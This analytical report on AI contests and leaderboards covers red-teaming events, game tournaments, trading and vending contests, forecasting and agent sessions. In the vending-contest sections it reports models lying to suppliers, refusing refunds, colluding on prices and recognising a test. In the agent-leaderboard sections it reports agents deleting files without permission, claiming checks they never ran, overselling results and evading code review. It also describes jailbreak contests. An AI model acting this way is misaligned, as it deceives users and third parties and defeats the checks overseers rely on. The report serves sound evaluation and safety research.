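Unlike a fixed test, people can adapt to a model's defences. In the talk, Zou argued that a good score on a fixed test can create a false sense of security. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, similarly argues in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that contests give evaluators a better chance to see how defences will hold up against real adversaries, especially for models that already resist the known attacks.

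Events can also expose problems that nobody planned to test for. While processing reports, judges at DEF CON 2024 discovered that the event's setup connected OLMo to its safety filter more permissively than they had expected. The system responded to a suspicious request by prompting OLMo again with added instructions to refuse, rather than blocking the request. Testing the model or the filter separately could have missed this.

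Kennedy and colleagues argue that the public brings knowledge companies lack. An in-house team may be too uniform, and may look only for harms the developer has already named. This is plausible, particularly for insults or stereotypes that someone from another country wouldn't recognise. An organiser could test it by giving the same models to an in-house team and a public one, then counting the kinds of failure that only one team found.

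Red-teaming events also train people. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge LLMail-Inject* (2025) lists educating the wider community as one reason for the contest. The best attacker on Gray Swan's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne, and the company now offers beginners' challenges, certificates and a route to paid work. It needs new attackers because, as its chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn, attacking agents takes much more technical expertise than fooling a chatbot did, and fewer people are now both able and willing to do it.

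This shortage makes trends hard to interpret. If the success rate falls from one year to the next, the models may have become safer, or the best attackers may have found other work. The scenarios also change with each round. Fredrikson believes that companies have made their models substantially more robust since 2024, when skilled contestants could usually break even the best ones within about a day. He is probably right, but results from a contest with new tasks and different contestants can't establish that on their own.

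Finally, the events show the public and officials how AI systems fail. Someone who has talked a chatbot into inventing a law will probably be more careful about asking it for legal advice. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) treats raising public awareness of these failures, and focusing on communities' own concerns, as a purpose of public participation. At DEF CON 2023, the director of the White House science office spent an hour trying the challenges and talking to students. CyberScoop concluded that the event had shown wide gaps in the models' safety systems.

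### Is it security theatre?

Critics call red-teaming "security theatre", a term for measures that make people feel safer without protecting them. They object that companies and governments present it as an answer to every risk when it has no agreed method or standard for passing, but they don't usually claim that it is worthless.

The organisers' press release for the 2023 event, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* (Business Wire), led with attendance. Readers could learn that a crowd had made eight models misbehave, but not which models had done worst. Companies could say that thousands of hackers had tested their models, even though each hacker had less than an hour and no model had to reach any standard.

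*Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel et al., 2024) lists "AI red teaming is not safety benchmarking" among its main lessons. Companies that advertise a low attack count as a safety score ignore this lesson, as do critics who treat a high count as proof that one model is more dangerous than another.

Another problem is that AI companies sponsor the Gray Swan contests, and several also hire Gray Swan to test their models before release. Anthropic proposed the second contest and advised on its design, and its models did best. This isn't evidence of favouritism. The models had random names, which made it hard for contestants to go easy on any company, programs checked the harmful actions in most scenarios, and two government institutes received the full data. But outsiders have to rely on those institutes, because the organisers released only a small set of attacks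 on open models. They had good reason to withhold the rest, which would help criminals.

The companies also receive the attacks on their own models, which is one of the main benefits of the contests. But this makes the next result harder to interpret, because a developer may have fixed the underlying weakness or only trained the model to recognise last year's wording. The experiment that Zorz describes suggests that a model can learn only the wording even when it is trained on thousands of examples.

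The criticism that a public red-teaming event is theatre is strongest when the event's results can't change anything. It fits DEF CON 2024 badly, because the organisers rewrote OLMo's documentation in response to what people found. It also doesn't fit the Gray Swan contests very well, since they produced attacks that developers and governments can keep using. The contests would be easier to defend if each company said what it changed afterwards. Gray Swan could help by rerunning the old attacks, along with new variations, and publishing how many still worked on each company's newest model.

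## What do game tournaments and other AI contests measure?

Contests between AI models don't need voters. The rules of chess determine which model has won, and a bank balance shows which has made the most money. But a weaker model can easily win a contest with only a few games. The result also depends on the harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions. Even when the better player wins, the result may show only that the model is good at that one game.

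### Why a short knockout often picks the wrong winner

Kaggle publicly launched its Game Arena with a chess knockout in August 2025. According to Take Take Take's *Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Tournament*, the eight models played up to four games per match. Pinhata (2025), in *Grok 4 Dominates AI Chess Tournament Day 1*, reported that all four quarter-finals ended 4–0. OpenAI's o3 won its semi-final and the final by the same score, as Chessdom reported in *o3 OpenAI wins Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Chess*, so it won all 12 of its games.

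Most contests are closer than that. Suppose one player has a 60% chance of winning each game against any of her seven opponents, and there are no draws. She wins a best-of-three match by winning the first two games, or by splitting them and winning the third:

0.6² + 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.648

To win the tournament she has to win three matches in a row, and her chance of doing that is 0.648³, or about 27%. If the other seven players are as good as each other, each has about a 10% chance. She is still the favourite, but a weaker player wins the tournament nearly three times out of four.

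| Games per match | Chance of winning a match | Chance of winning the tournament |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 22% |
| Best of 3 | 65% | 27% |
| Best of 7 | 71% | 36% |
| Best of 17 | 80% | 51% |
| Best of 79 | 97% | 90% |

Second place is even less reliable. If the organisers draw an eight-player bracket at random, the two best players land in the same half three times out of seven, and then they can't both reach the final.

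*Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, published by Kaggle's owner, Google, said in advance that the final leaderboard would come from an all-play-all system rather than the exhibition. Chessdom quotes the organisers as saying that each pair played more than 40 times, mostly off camera. With 28 pairs, that is at least 1,120 games, compared with at most 28 in a bracket of four-game matches.

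From those games, the organisers estimated that o3 played at a human rating of about 1686 and Grok 4, the losing finalist, at about 1395. A player with that advantage scores about 84% per game and wins four in a row about half the time, so the 4–0 final was unsurprising. But four games couldn't have established the gap, because a player who wins only 47% of games still wins four in a row about 5% of the time.

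The models played from text alone, without tools or any check that their moves were legal, so they had to work out the legal moves themselves. A harness that listed those moves might have produced a different ranking. The Spectator Australia's chess column noted that the openings often made sense, presumably because the models had memorised them, and that serious errors came later.

### How Kaggle ranks models across ten games

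In early 2026, Google added poker and Werewolf, a game of bluffing and accusation, to Game Arena. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* explained that poker would test how models handle risk and uncertainty. By November, *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) had ranked 39 models on ten games.

Both players can see the whole board in five of the games: chess, checkers, Four in a Row, Dots and Boxes, and Lines of Action. Poker, a bargaining game and Dark Hex involve hidden information; in Dark Hex, players can't see their opponent's stones. The last two are a word game inspired by Codenames and a coin-collecting game. In both, two copies of one model play as a team against two copies of another.

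Giving every pair its full allowance of matches would have taken 384,200 episodes and cost about $3.8 million. (An episode is one complete contest, which in poker lasts 100 hands.) Kaggle saves money by playing fewer matches between models whose order is already clear. Its scheduler handles each game separately and repeats the same steps about every four minutes:

1. It fits a Bradley–Terry model to the finished matches, counting a draw as half a win.
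2. For each pair, it divides the estimated gap by the gap's standard error and converts the result into a confidence, *q*, that the leader really is better. This is 50% for a pair with no results and approaches 100% as the evidence builds up.
3. If *q* is 95% or less, the pair keeps its full target of *T* matches. Above 95%, the target falls to T × [1 − ((q − 0.95)/0.05)³], rounded down.
4. It requests however many matches the pair still needs to reach its target.

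In poker, *T* is 100 for each seating order. When the scheduler is 98% confident about a pair, the target falls to 78, so if the pair has played 60 matches, the scheduler requests another 18. At 99% the target is 48, and the scheduler requests no more. If surprising results reduce the confidence, the target rises again. The scheduler can also play a match twice from the same starting conditions with the seats swapped, so that neither model benefits from moving first or getting better cards.

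Pairs within 40 rating points of each other used 96% of their allowance, while pairs at least 500 points apart used about 16%. Overall, Kaggle needed 147,015 episodes, a saving of 61.7%. That figure slightly overstates the efficiency because the scheduler counted each episode in the two team games as four results, so its confidence estimates rose too quickly. The saving in the other eight games was 61.9%.

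The saving also depends on the allowances, which Kaggle set for practical reasons instead of calculating how many matches it needed. Testing whether the shorter schedule ranks the models correctly is more informative. Plomecka and colleagues replayed the scheduler on an earlier chess tournament in which 18 models had played a full round-robin of 6,120 games. Using 1,462 of those games, the scheduler found the correct top five every time, while spreading the same number of games evenly found it only 55% of the time. The researchers haven't been able to repeat this check on real matches in the other nine games because a full set would cost another $2.4 million.

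Plomecka and colleagues combine the games by fitting one Bradley–Terry model to all the results, giving every game the same total weight. Otherwise poker, with 29,932 episodes, would count more than three times as much as chess, with 8,838. Equal weighting is still a choice, and it makes board games with no hidden information count for half the score. Under each of six other ways of combining the results, at least four of the top five models stayed in the top five.

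Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came first with 424 points, 63 ahead of Gemini 4 Argon, so it would be expected to beat Argon about 59% of the time. Claude Fable 5.2 was third and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra fourth. The confidence intervals are about ±7 points. The first model is 140 points ahead of the fifth, compared with 21 on Arena's text leaderboard in November, so the games separate the best models much more clearly than the votes do. Google's own staff run the contest, however.

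The combined score can hide large differences between games. Claude Opus 5 is 8th overall and 6th at checkers, but 26th at chess. To show what each model is good at, Plomecka and colleagues asked 15 researchers to rate how much each game demands six skills: planning, tactics, spatial reasoning, dealing with uncertainty, understanding other players, and language. A model gets a high score for a skill if it does well in the games that demand that skill most.

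In the first release, Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had almost the same overall rating, 247 and 243. Opus was stronger on planning, tactics and spatial reasoning, while Sol was stronger at dealing with uncertainty, other players and language. This breakdown is much more useful than the overall ratings. But Opus used 1.7 to 2.9 times as many reasoning tokens per turn as Sol in the board games it won, and Sol used more than twice as many as Opus in poker and bargaining. The differences in skill scores may partly reflect where each model used more reasoning tokens. And because ten games can't cleanly separate six skills, a model that had memorized chess openings would get some credit for planning.

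### One run is not enough: Pokémon and Alpha Arena

Livestreamed Pokémon runs show how much a harness can matter. Anthropic began streaming Claude 3.7 Sonnet's attempt at Pokémon Red in February 2025, and the model wandered around the same caves for days. That May, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue, a nearly identical game, on a stream run by Joel Zhang, an independent developer.

Gemini was not necessarily the better player, because it had more help than Claude. Zhang's harness gave it a text description of the map, including which squares it could walk on, and separate helpers for planning routes and solving boulder puzzles. According to Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5, the first complete run took 813 hours, during which Zhang was still improving the harness. The next, with a finished harness, took about 406. The faster time reflects the harness as well as the model,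 and Zhang asked people not to treat the stream as a benchmark. With one or two runs per model, nobody could tell how much luck affected the results.

Alpha Arena has the same problem with real money. In its first season, which ended on 3 November 2025, the research company Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrencies. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* explains that it wanted to know whether a model could trade systematically "with minimal guidance". ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives the final balances:

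| Model | Final balance |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 |
| DeepSeek | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 |
| Grok | $4,208 |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 |

One season can't show whether Qwen was the best trader, even though it gained 22% while another model lost 59%. The six final balances averaged about $7,050, with a standard deviation of about $3,450. If all six models had been equally good and their results had varied that much by luck, the best of them would have finished with about $11,400 on average. Qwen's result was only slightly better.

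The ranking also changed during the season. Datawallet's *Alpha Arena (Nof1 AI) Explained* recorded DeepSeek in first place at one point with a gain of 46%, most of which it later lost. If Nof1 had ended the contest that day, a different model would have won. More trades within one season wouldn't fully solve this problem, because every model faced the same market. A model that bets on rising prices does well when prices rise, even if it trades with little understanding.

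The next season had a better design. ForkLog's *New Season of AI Trading Tournament Kicks Off* reports that Nof1 put up $320,000, ran several competitions at once and added US stocks. Running the same model several times under different conditions would show whether it keeps winning.

### What the vending machine balance hides

Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents, runs a contest in which models manage simulated vending machines. In *Vending-Bench 2*, each model starts with $500 and has one simulated year to make money. It has to find suppliers online, negotiate by email, set prices and deal with customers who want refunds. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and others go out of business. The instructions tell the model that only its bank balance at the end of the year counts. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

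In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run vending machines at the same location. The models can email each other, trade and send money, but Andon Labs scores each model individually.

GPT-5.6 Sol won the July 2026 round with about $7,400, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with $7,000 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 with $3,200, according to TechFeed. Sol and Opus finished with similar totals but treated customers and rivals differently. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus paid customers $8.54 in refunds over six runs, while Sol paid $655. Opus also broke 11 truces with its rivals, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi. In one run, Opus reasoned that ignoring refund requests would save money because there was no clear penalty.

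Sol dealt unfairly with its rivals. According to TechCrunch, quoted in Reece (2026), it persuaded them to sell drinks for no less than $2.15 and then immediately charged $2.14. Neither the balances nor the refunds alone would show this.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives a fuller account of a later round, with each model's emails and reasoning as evidence. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows it made the number up on purpose. This matters because models often misremember prices.

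| Model | Average balance over four arena games | Conduct across solo and arena runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $10,530 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it hadn't been charged for, sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $8,094 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected collusion about 30 times |
| Grok 4.7 | $7,930 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments, refused most refunds |

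Opus 5.5 once reduced the prices it had paid by about 21% and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged the lower amounts. In another run, it claimed to be paying $1.00 for sodas that cost it $1.35, and the new supplier matched the invented price. Either false claim would raise its score if it worked, and nobody could detect it from the balance.

These findings come from six solo runs per model and four arena games. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games, but some model would win at least three about a third of the time even if all three were equally good. The solo runs are better evidence that GPT-6 Sol was ahead, since it averaged $14,428, compared with $10,537 for Grok and $9,235 for Opus.

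A few runs can be more convincing as evidence of how a model behaves. Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its arena games, while Opus 5.5 did so in none of its four. If both models were equally likely to collude, a split this complete would have a 1 in 210 chance of occurring. They faced different opponents, which could explain part of the difference, but Opus 5.5 also wrote down its reasons for refusing.

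Earlier rounds show that models' conduct doesn't improve steadily. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* found that Opus 4.8 had dropped most of its predecessors' deceptive tactics, although it still sometimes fixed prices. It also scored worse. Two weeks later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that Claude Fable 5 had gone back to lying to suppliers and had planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock. Honest models don't always score worse, though. GPT-6 Astra averaged $15,515, more than any of these models, and Andon Labs never caught it lying.

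The contest puts the models under unusual pressure. They are instructed to maximise profit and face no penalty for misconduct, and in the July round a management address answered every complaint with the same automatic message. *Andon Labs*, an online digest of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, adds that the arena's instructions threatened the less profitable agents with shutdown. The results show what a model may do under those conditions but do not measure how often it cheats in ordinary use.

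Some models also recognise that they are in a simulation. In November 2026, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) relayed Andon Labs' finding that Claude Fable 5.2 had recognised the solo version and remembered details from the paper about it. The model suspected that bankrupt suppliers were traps and that complaints were test questions. It placed small orders, missed out on wholesale prices and finished 12th with $9,628. Andon Labs thought that this caution explained only part of the poor result. If a model behaved honestly because it suspected a test, its results would be even harder to interpret, since it would appear more honest than it is.

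### Forecasting, where reality settles the question

In a forecasting contest, participants estimate the probabilities of future outcomes, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. The organisers score the estimates once the outcomes are known. Voters can't raise a model's score by preferring a wrong answer for its style, and the answers can't leak into a model's training data because they don't exist yet.

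The outcomes of forecasting questions don't show how hard the questions were. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that a perfect record of predicting whether the sun will rise is unimpressive, so forecasters can only be measured against each other. The forecasting site Metaculus compares them in two ways.

Metaculus's most popular contest is the Metaculus Cup, which bots can enter but not win prizes in (Metaculus, 2026). In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places, as AFP reported the following month. No AI had won before, and earlier results were much weaker. According to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), one of Metaculus's own bots came 33rd of 1,130 in the spring, but it would also have come 33rd among just the 54 people who answered most of the questions. Bots don't miss questions, so they easily outrank people who answer only a few.

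That doesn't explain the September result, since the winners also beat the most active people. But each cup uses only one sample of questions, and the winner of a large field usually benefits from luck as well as skill.

In the second, more controlled comparison, Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on some of the questions the bots answer. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals answered 96 questions and won by about 20 points per question. On Metaculus's logarithmic scale, this means they gave roughly 22% more probability to what actually happened. Wilson and Bash (2025), in *Q2 AI Benchmark Results*, put the chance of such a lead arising by luck at 1 in 100,000.

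The gap had almost disappeared by the spring of 2026, when Metaculus compared them on 99 questions. On questions from May to August 2026, the professionals led by 0.26 points per question. Ben Wilson of Metaculus called this a statistical tie in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026).

The 2025 lead and its p-value imply a standard error of about 4.5 points. If the summer comparison was similarly noisy, its margin of error was about ±9 points, so either team could be moderately better despite the tie. The fall from 20 points to almost nothing is much too large to be noise of that size.

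The harness also matters in forecasting tournaments. Metaculus' *FutureEval forecasting bot maker survey* found that once everyone was using leading models, the software around them made a much larger difference. Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) therefore also describes a separate leaderboard on which every model gets the same prompt. That leaderboard is better for finding out which model forecasts best, while the tournaments show what a model and a skilled developer can do together.

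Results from another test, ForecastBench, support the same conclusion. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI with people who have an outstanding forecasting record. But *The copier line* points out that forecasters on ForecastBench could see the market price for some questions. Of 527 forecasters, 442 would have done better by copying that price, and none demonstrably beat it. Parity may therefore partly reflect that the AI systems and the experts were both close to the market.

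### Do the winners do well at other tasks?

Google argued when it launched Game Arena that planning and adapting in a game is analogous to the thinking that science and business require. The analogy isn't evidence that skill at games carries over to that work. Stockfish, a specialised chess program that can't write a sentence, would beat every model in Game Arena at chess.

Contest results are more likely to carry over to other tasks for general-purpose models, because whatever makes them better at one task may help with others. In November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon was first in Game Arena's ten games, in Andon Labs' solo vending contest and on Arena's text leaderboard. These contests score models in very different ways, using game moves, money and votes, so the agreement probably reflects real ability.

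The rankings agree much less below first place. Across 16 of the models that have scores on both Game Arena and the solo vending contest, the rank correlation is about 0.54. With so few models, the true figure could be anywhere from about zero to 0.8. Claude Fable 5.2 was third in the games and 12th in the vending contest. Claude Opus 4.7 was 29th of 39 in the games but third on Andon Labs' leaderboard when GPT-6 Astra came out.

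Even success at familiar games may not carry over to new ones. ARC-AGI-3 puts models into games they have never played and measures how efficiently they learn the rules. Game Arena had rated Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol almost equal, but Opus scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 and Sol scored 7.8%, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Only Sol ran at its maximum reasoning setting, so extra reasoning doesn't explain Opus's lead.

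Contests can also reward traits that users don't want. In *A Robot is Sprinting Towards You*, Liang (2026) put eleven models into a battle royale, where the last survivor wins. Grok 4.1 Fast won 43% of the 30 games, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept inviting its opponents to team up and telling them where it was. Liang concluded that people would prefer Claude for most real jobs.

The most direct check is to give the models real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks that the research organisation Epoch AI needed done. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Forecasting contests have an advantage here because they score the same kind of work that someone who wants forecasts would use.

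## Can people's real use of models replace their votes?

Since June 2026, Arena has ranked AI agents on its Agent Arena leaderboard without asking anyone to choose between two answers. A visitor gives an agent a job, and Arena scores the agent on what happens while they work together. This can reveal things that a vote can't, such as whether the agent's commands ran, but much of the score still depends on whether the visitor was pleased.

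### Why agents are hard to vote on

A blind vote works when a visitor can read two answers in a minute or so, but an agent may write dozens of files before there is a result to judge. In one week before the launch, Arena counted 160,480 tasks in 128,244 sessions, with an average of 16.5 tool calls per session. In a tool call, the model runs a command, searches the web or edits a file. One visitor's session on control software for an underwater vehicle took 494 tool calls. Few people would wait through a job that long twice to compare the results.

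Most of the tasks look like real work. Writing and debugging code made up about 26% of them, and research, planning and creating documents were also common. In 45% of opening messages, visitors asked the model to do a whole piece of work, and in 28% they asked for advice.

### The five original signals

Arena scored each session on five signals:

| Signal | What counts in the agent's favour | What it mainly measures |
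|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The visitor's last click on a task is "approve" | Approval |
| Praise vs. complaint | Messages of praise outnumber complaints | Approval |
| Steerability | The visitor corrects the agent and accepts the fix | Approval of a repair |
| Bash recovery | After a failed command, the agent needs few further commands before one works | Observed behaviour |
| Tool hallucination | The agent never calls a tool that doesn't exist | Observed behaviour |

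(Bash is a program that runs typed commands on a computer.)

The last two signals, whether a command runs without an error and whether a tool exists, don't depend on anyone's taste. The other three depend on the visitor and make up 60% of the score in a simple average. Compared with a blind vote, these three at least concern a job the visitor wanted done, and the visitor may have tried the result before clicking.

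### From sessions to a score

Arena calls its method "causal tracing". It has four steps:

1. Arena picks the model for each session at random.
2. It records the outcome of the session on each signal.
3. For each signal, it estimates how much better or worse sessions go with a given model than with the average model. Statisticians call this difference a treatment effect, as in a drug trial.
4. It averages the effects across the signals. At launch it called the result "net improvement".

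If *Y* is the outcome of a session and *T* is the model, then the effect of model *t* is

τ(t) = E[Y | T = t] − E[Y]

The first term is the average outcome with model *t*, and the second is the average across all models, with each model counted equally. Some models may appear more often than others, so Arena weights each session by *q/p*, where *p* is the probability of drawing that session's model and *q* is the probability if all models were equally likely. It also gives more weight to recent sessions.

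Here is an example with three models, 1,000 sessions and one signal, success:

| Model | Sessions | Successes | Success rate | Weight per session | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 420 | 70% | 0.56 | +10 ± 4.5 |
| B | 300 | 180 | 60% | 1.11 | 0 ± 5.1 |
| C | 100 | 50 | 50% | 3.33 | −10 ± 6.9 |

The overall success rate is 65%, which is high because A, the best model, had the most sessions. Weighting the models equally gives a baseline of 60%, the plain average of their three rates. Without the weights, B would appear to lower the success rate by 5 points only because Arena showed A so often.

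The effect depends on which other models are on the site. At launch, Arena gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5, on its high setting, the top score of +10.7%. By 13 August the leaderboard had grown to 49 models, and Arena (2026) listed the same model at +7.73%. GPT-5.5 may not have become worse, since stronger newcomers such as Claude Opus 5 had raised the average. For the same reason, the +20.35% that Arena later gave Claude Opus 5.5 doesn't mean it was about twice as good as GPT-5.5 had been in June.

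### What the signals can miss

Averaging the signals can hide the reason for a score. An agent that is 15 points above average on the three approval signals and 15 points below on the two behavioural ones gets +3, and so does an agent that is 3 points above average on all five. The first agent is pleasant to work with but uses its tools poorly. Arena has published the separate signals from the start, so readers can see this difference if they look beyond the first column.

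Like votes, the approval signals miss problems that people don't notice. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* argues that AI systems are improving faster at making their work seem good than at doing good work, especially where the work is hard to check. Arena found that when visitors asked for several things at once, the agent dropped one without telling them 8% of the time. A visitor may click "approve" before noticing the omission.

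Steerability can also reward agents for giving in. After users corrected them, agents sounded firm 26% of the time, but declined to make the change only 2.7% of the time and argued that the user was wrong only 1.4% of the time. If the user was wrong, an agent that breaks working code by complying may still get credit for a successful correction.

Bash recovery has a different problem. If the signal covers only sessions with errors, it can make a more careful agent look worse. Suppose one agent makes 90 typing errors, each fixed by the next command, and 10 hard errors that take six commands each to fix. It averages 1.5 commands per error. A second agent makes only the 10 hard errors, so it averages six and looks four times worse.

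Random assignment makes all of one model's sessions comparable with all of another's, but not the subset of sessions in which something went wrong, because the model affects which sessions those are. Steerability counts only visitors who corrected the agent, and confirmed success counts only those who clicked a button, so both measures could be distorted in the same way.

### The November index

On 18 November 2026, Arena replaced the percentages with the Agent Arena Index, which it said would give clearer scores. Arena now publishes separate indexes for coding, knowledge work and chat. The new numbers resemble the scores from Arena's blind votes, but nobody votes between two agents, so a 100-point lead on the index doesn't mean winning 64% of comparisons, as it would in the blind-vote scores.

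Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) for 22 November covers 69 models and about 1.06 million sessions. It lists four signals: task completion, praise vs. complaint, steerability and bash reliability. It no longer lists calls to non-existent tools, and bash reliability has replaced bash recovery. If bash reliability also counts how often commands fail, as its name suggests, it should be fairer to careful agents.

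| Model (maximum setting) | Coding Index | Task completion | Median cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1,487 | 1,338 | $33.11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,380 | 1,334 | $8.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1,329 | 1,346 | $8.38 |

Fable 5.2 is 158 points ahead of Sonnet 5.5 overall but 8 points behind it on task completion, so its lead must come mostly from the other three signals. Fable may be easier to correct or run fewer commands that fail, which would matter to many programmers. It is also possible that visitors just praise it more. Someone who cares mainly about finishing tasks could choose Sonnet and pay about a quarter as much.

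Cost may be one of the most useful things Arena learns from real use. It found that some models with low advertised prices were expensive in practice, because they took more steps or users needed more turns to get what they wanted. A vote on the finished answer would not measure this added cost.

### Looking for misconduct

The same records can show whether agents do things they shouldn't. In October 2026, Arena introduced its Alignment Index, which compares 27 models across 90,000 real agent sessions. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and xAI's Grok 4.7 scored among the highest, and newer generations did better than older ones. Even the leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they hadn't. A visitor who was told that all the tests had passed would probably be pleased, and could learn only from the log that the agent never ran them.

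A model can rank high on the index and still be dishonest in other settings. Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, for example, both lied to suppliers in Andon Labs' vending contest. Arena's sessions would seldom reveal such lying, because users who want something like a website rarely give an agent a reason to cheat a third party.

Divided evenly, 90,000 sessions come to about 3,300 per model. That is enough to distinguish a 1% failure rate from a 2% rate, but distinguishing 1% from 1.5% would take about 7,700 sessions per model.

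Session length also matters, because an agent has more chances to fail in a longer session. If every tool call had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious failure, a session of average length would have about a 1.6% chance of at least one, and the underwater-vehicle session about a 39% chance. An agent that people trust with longer jobs could therefore fail in a larger share of its sessions than another agent that is equally reliable at each step. Comparing failure rates for sessions of similar length would help, although the model also affects session length.

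### Why random assignment matters

A study of misconduct by coding agents shows what can go wrong when users choose their own models. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined about 8,600 real sessions for the research organisation Transluce. Some came from SWE-chat, a public dataset, and the rest from Transluce's own work. The study looked for two kinds of misconduct:

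- **Overselling success**: the agent makes its work sound more complete or better tested than it is. One agent announced that it had converted a set of tests, although it had deleted one that it couldn't get to work.
- **Monitor evasion**: the agent weakens a check on its work without the user's permission, for example by merging code without the required review.

A case counted as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences. Of the SWE-chat sessions, 1.9% contained severe monitor evasion and 1.8% contained severe overselling. For Transluce's own sessions, the figures were 0.0% and 0.1%.

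Zhang warns against using the data to compare models, because each model served a different, non-random set of sessions. The gap between the two sources could make such a comparison misleading. Two models could behave identically, with severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of SWE-chat sessions and none of Transluce's. If 90% of the first model's sessions came from SWE-chat and 90% of the second's came from Transluce, their overall rates would be 1.71% and 0.19%, making the first look nine times as bad.

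One user can also have a large effect. A single SWE-chat user accounted for almost half of the severe cases of monitor evasion, possibly because that user's projects had explicit rules about code review, so agents there had a required review to evade. Whichever model this user preferred would look unusually dishonest.

When a site assigns models at random, every model gets roughly the same mix of strict and careless users and of easy and hard jobs, though small samples will still differ by chance. Random assignment makes Arena's method much better than Zhang's for comparing models. Zhang's data have the advantage of coming from people working on their own projects with tools they had chosen, rather than from visitors to a site that ranks AI.

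### When AI models do the judging

Nobody can read a million agent sessions, so researchers use language models to label them. In Zhang's study, a model labeled each session using written rules. The researchers checked samples by hand while refining the rules, and used a second model to generate arguments against the severe verdicts.

Even a good judge can distort the results when misconduct is rare. If a judge catches 90% of bad sessions and wrongly flags 1% of good ones, it will flag about 1.9% of sessions from an agent that misbehaves in 1% of them, and more than half of those flags will be false. It will flag about 1.4% of sessions from an agent that misbehaves in 0.5% of them. The first agent's flag rate is only about 30% higher, even though it misbehaves twice as often.

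AI judges may also be partial. In July 2026, Arena added AutoEval scores to its leaderboards, which give a new model a rating on real tasks while it waits for human votes. Two months later, Arena reported that AI judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do. If people chose a model's answers 40% of the time, for example, the same model acting as judge would choose them 68% of the time. On Arena's scale, that would turn a deficit of 70 points into a lead of about 130. (The 70% must be an average, since a model that people preferred 60% of the time couldn't prefer itself 102% of the time.)

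Some of this preference may be justified. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) points out that a stronger model may favour its own answers because they are better. Arena's comparison can't settle this, because it uses human votes as the standard. If voters miss an error that the judge detects, the judge will seem biased even though it is right.

Other researchers have tried to separate bias from quality. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, compared judges' scores with reference judgments of each answer's quality. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, found a flaw in the usual experiments and estimated that correcting it could reduce measurement error by 89.6%. Such errors might arise because a model that can't solve a problem may also fail to recognise a wrong solution,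 whoever wrote it. When the wrong solution is its own, the mistake looks like bias. The true bias could therefore be much smaller than many studies suggest.

Letting a model judge its own maker's products on a public leaderboard would still be unwise. Arena describes AutoEval's scores as calibrated, which should keep them close to human votes on average, but a model that the judge overrates could still start too high. A panel of judges from competing companies would reduce the problem, and each judge could skip comparisons that include its own company's models. Human votes will eventually correct a bad AutoEval score, but they can't be relied on to correct an agent's misconduct score, because visitors often don't know that anything went wrong.

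### What ordinary use can't show

Agent sessions are much harder to share than votes because they contain people's files and unfinished projects. Since October, visitors have also been able to connect their Gmail and Google Drive accounts. Arena has good reason to keep the sessions private, but as a result outsiders can't easily check whether a message labelled as a complaint was one. Independent checks would be particularly useful because Arena promotes its own product, Max, by citing its performance in Agent Arena. Arena could let outside researchers audit a random sample of sessions under a confidentiality agreement.

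Users also respond to the model they get. After the agent's first reply, 50% of visitors took back some control and 22% handed over more. Someone with a good agent may ask for something more ambitious and then complain when it fails, while someone with a weak agent may settle for less and thank it. The treatment effect includes these reactions, so it can correctly measure how much happier visitors were with one model than another and still be a poor measure of which model could do the harder job.

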